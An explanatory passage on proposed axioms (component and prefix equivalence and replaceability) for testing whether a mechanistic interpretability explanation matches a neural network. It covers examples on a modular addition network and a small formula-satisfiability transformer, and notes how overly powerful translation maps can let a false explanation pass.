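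They treat the network as a series of steps and the explanation as a program with the same number of steps. A function α translates the network's activations into the program's symbols, and another, γ, translates symbols back into activations. For the modular addition network, for example, a symbol might be a number from 0 to 112. The four main axioms compare the network with the program in different ways:

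| | Compare internal states | Compare the network's final output |
|---|---|---|
| One step of the program | Component equivalence | Component replaceability |
| All steps up to that point | Prefix equivalence | Prefix replaceability |

To test the axioms in the left-hand column, researchers translate the network's activations and check that they match the program's symbols. To test those in the right-hand column, they replace part of the network with the corresponding part of the program, translate the result back, and check that the network still gives the same answer. Each axiom may fail on at most a small share ε of inputs, and researchers can estimate the failure rate by counting failures on a test set.

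The lower row matters because errors can accumulate. If each of 20 steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, every step passes at ε = 5%, but on every input one of the steps is wrong. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues' evidence for the modulo-113 network resembles the checks on single steps but not those on several steps together.

They applied the axioms to that network and to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. The formulas have ten clauses and up to five variables. According to their explanation, the transformer first identifies the clauses and then tries different true and false values for the variables. This approach requires a program for the whole computation, which researchers don't have for a large language model.

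Palumbo and colleagues consider their axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient. A false explanation can satisfy all four if the translations are powerful enough. Suppose a network computes its answer only in the last step, but one can work out the input from its activations at any earlier step. In a false program, the first step could compute the answer and the others just pass it on. α could make this program fit by working out the input from the activations and computing the answer itself. γ could then turn that answer into the activations from any example with the same answer. Every check would succeed, even though the program computes the answer at the wrong step.

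Restricting α to something simple, such as a linear probe, would make this much harder, but the four axioms don't require that restriction. On a compiled transformer, researchers would notice the mistake at once because they know which layer computes the answer.
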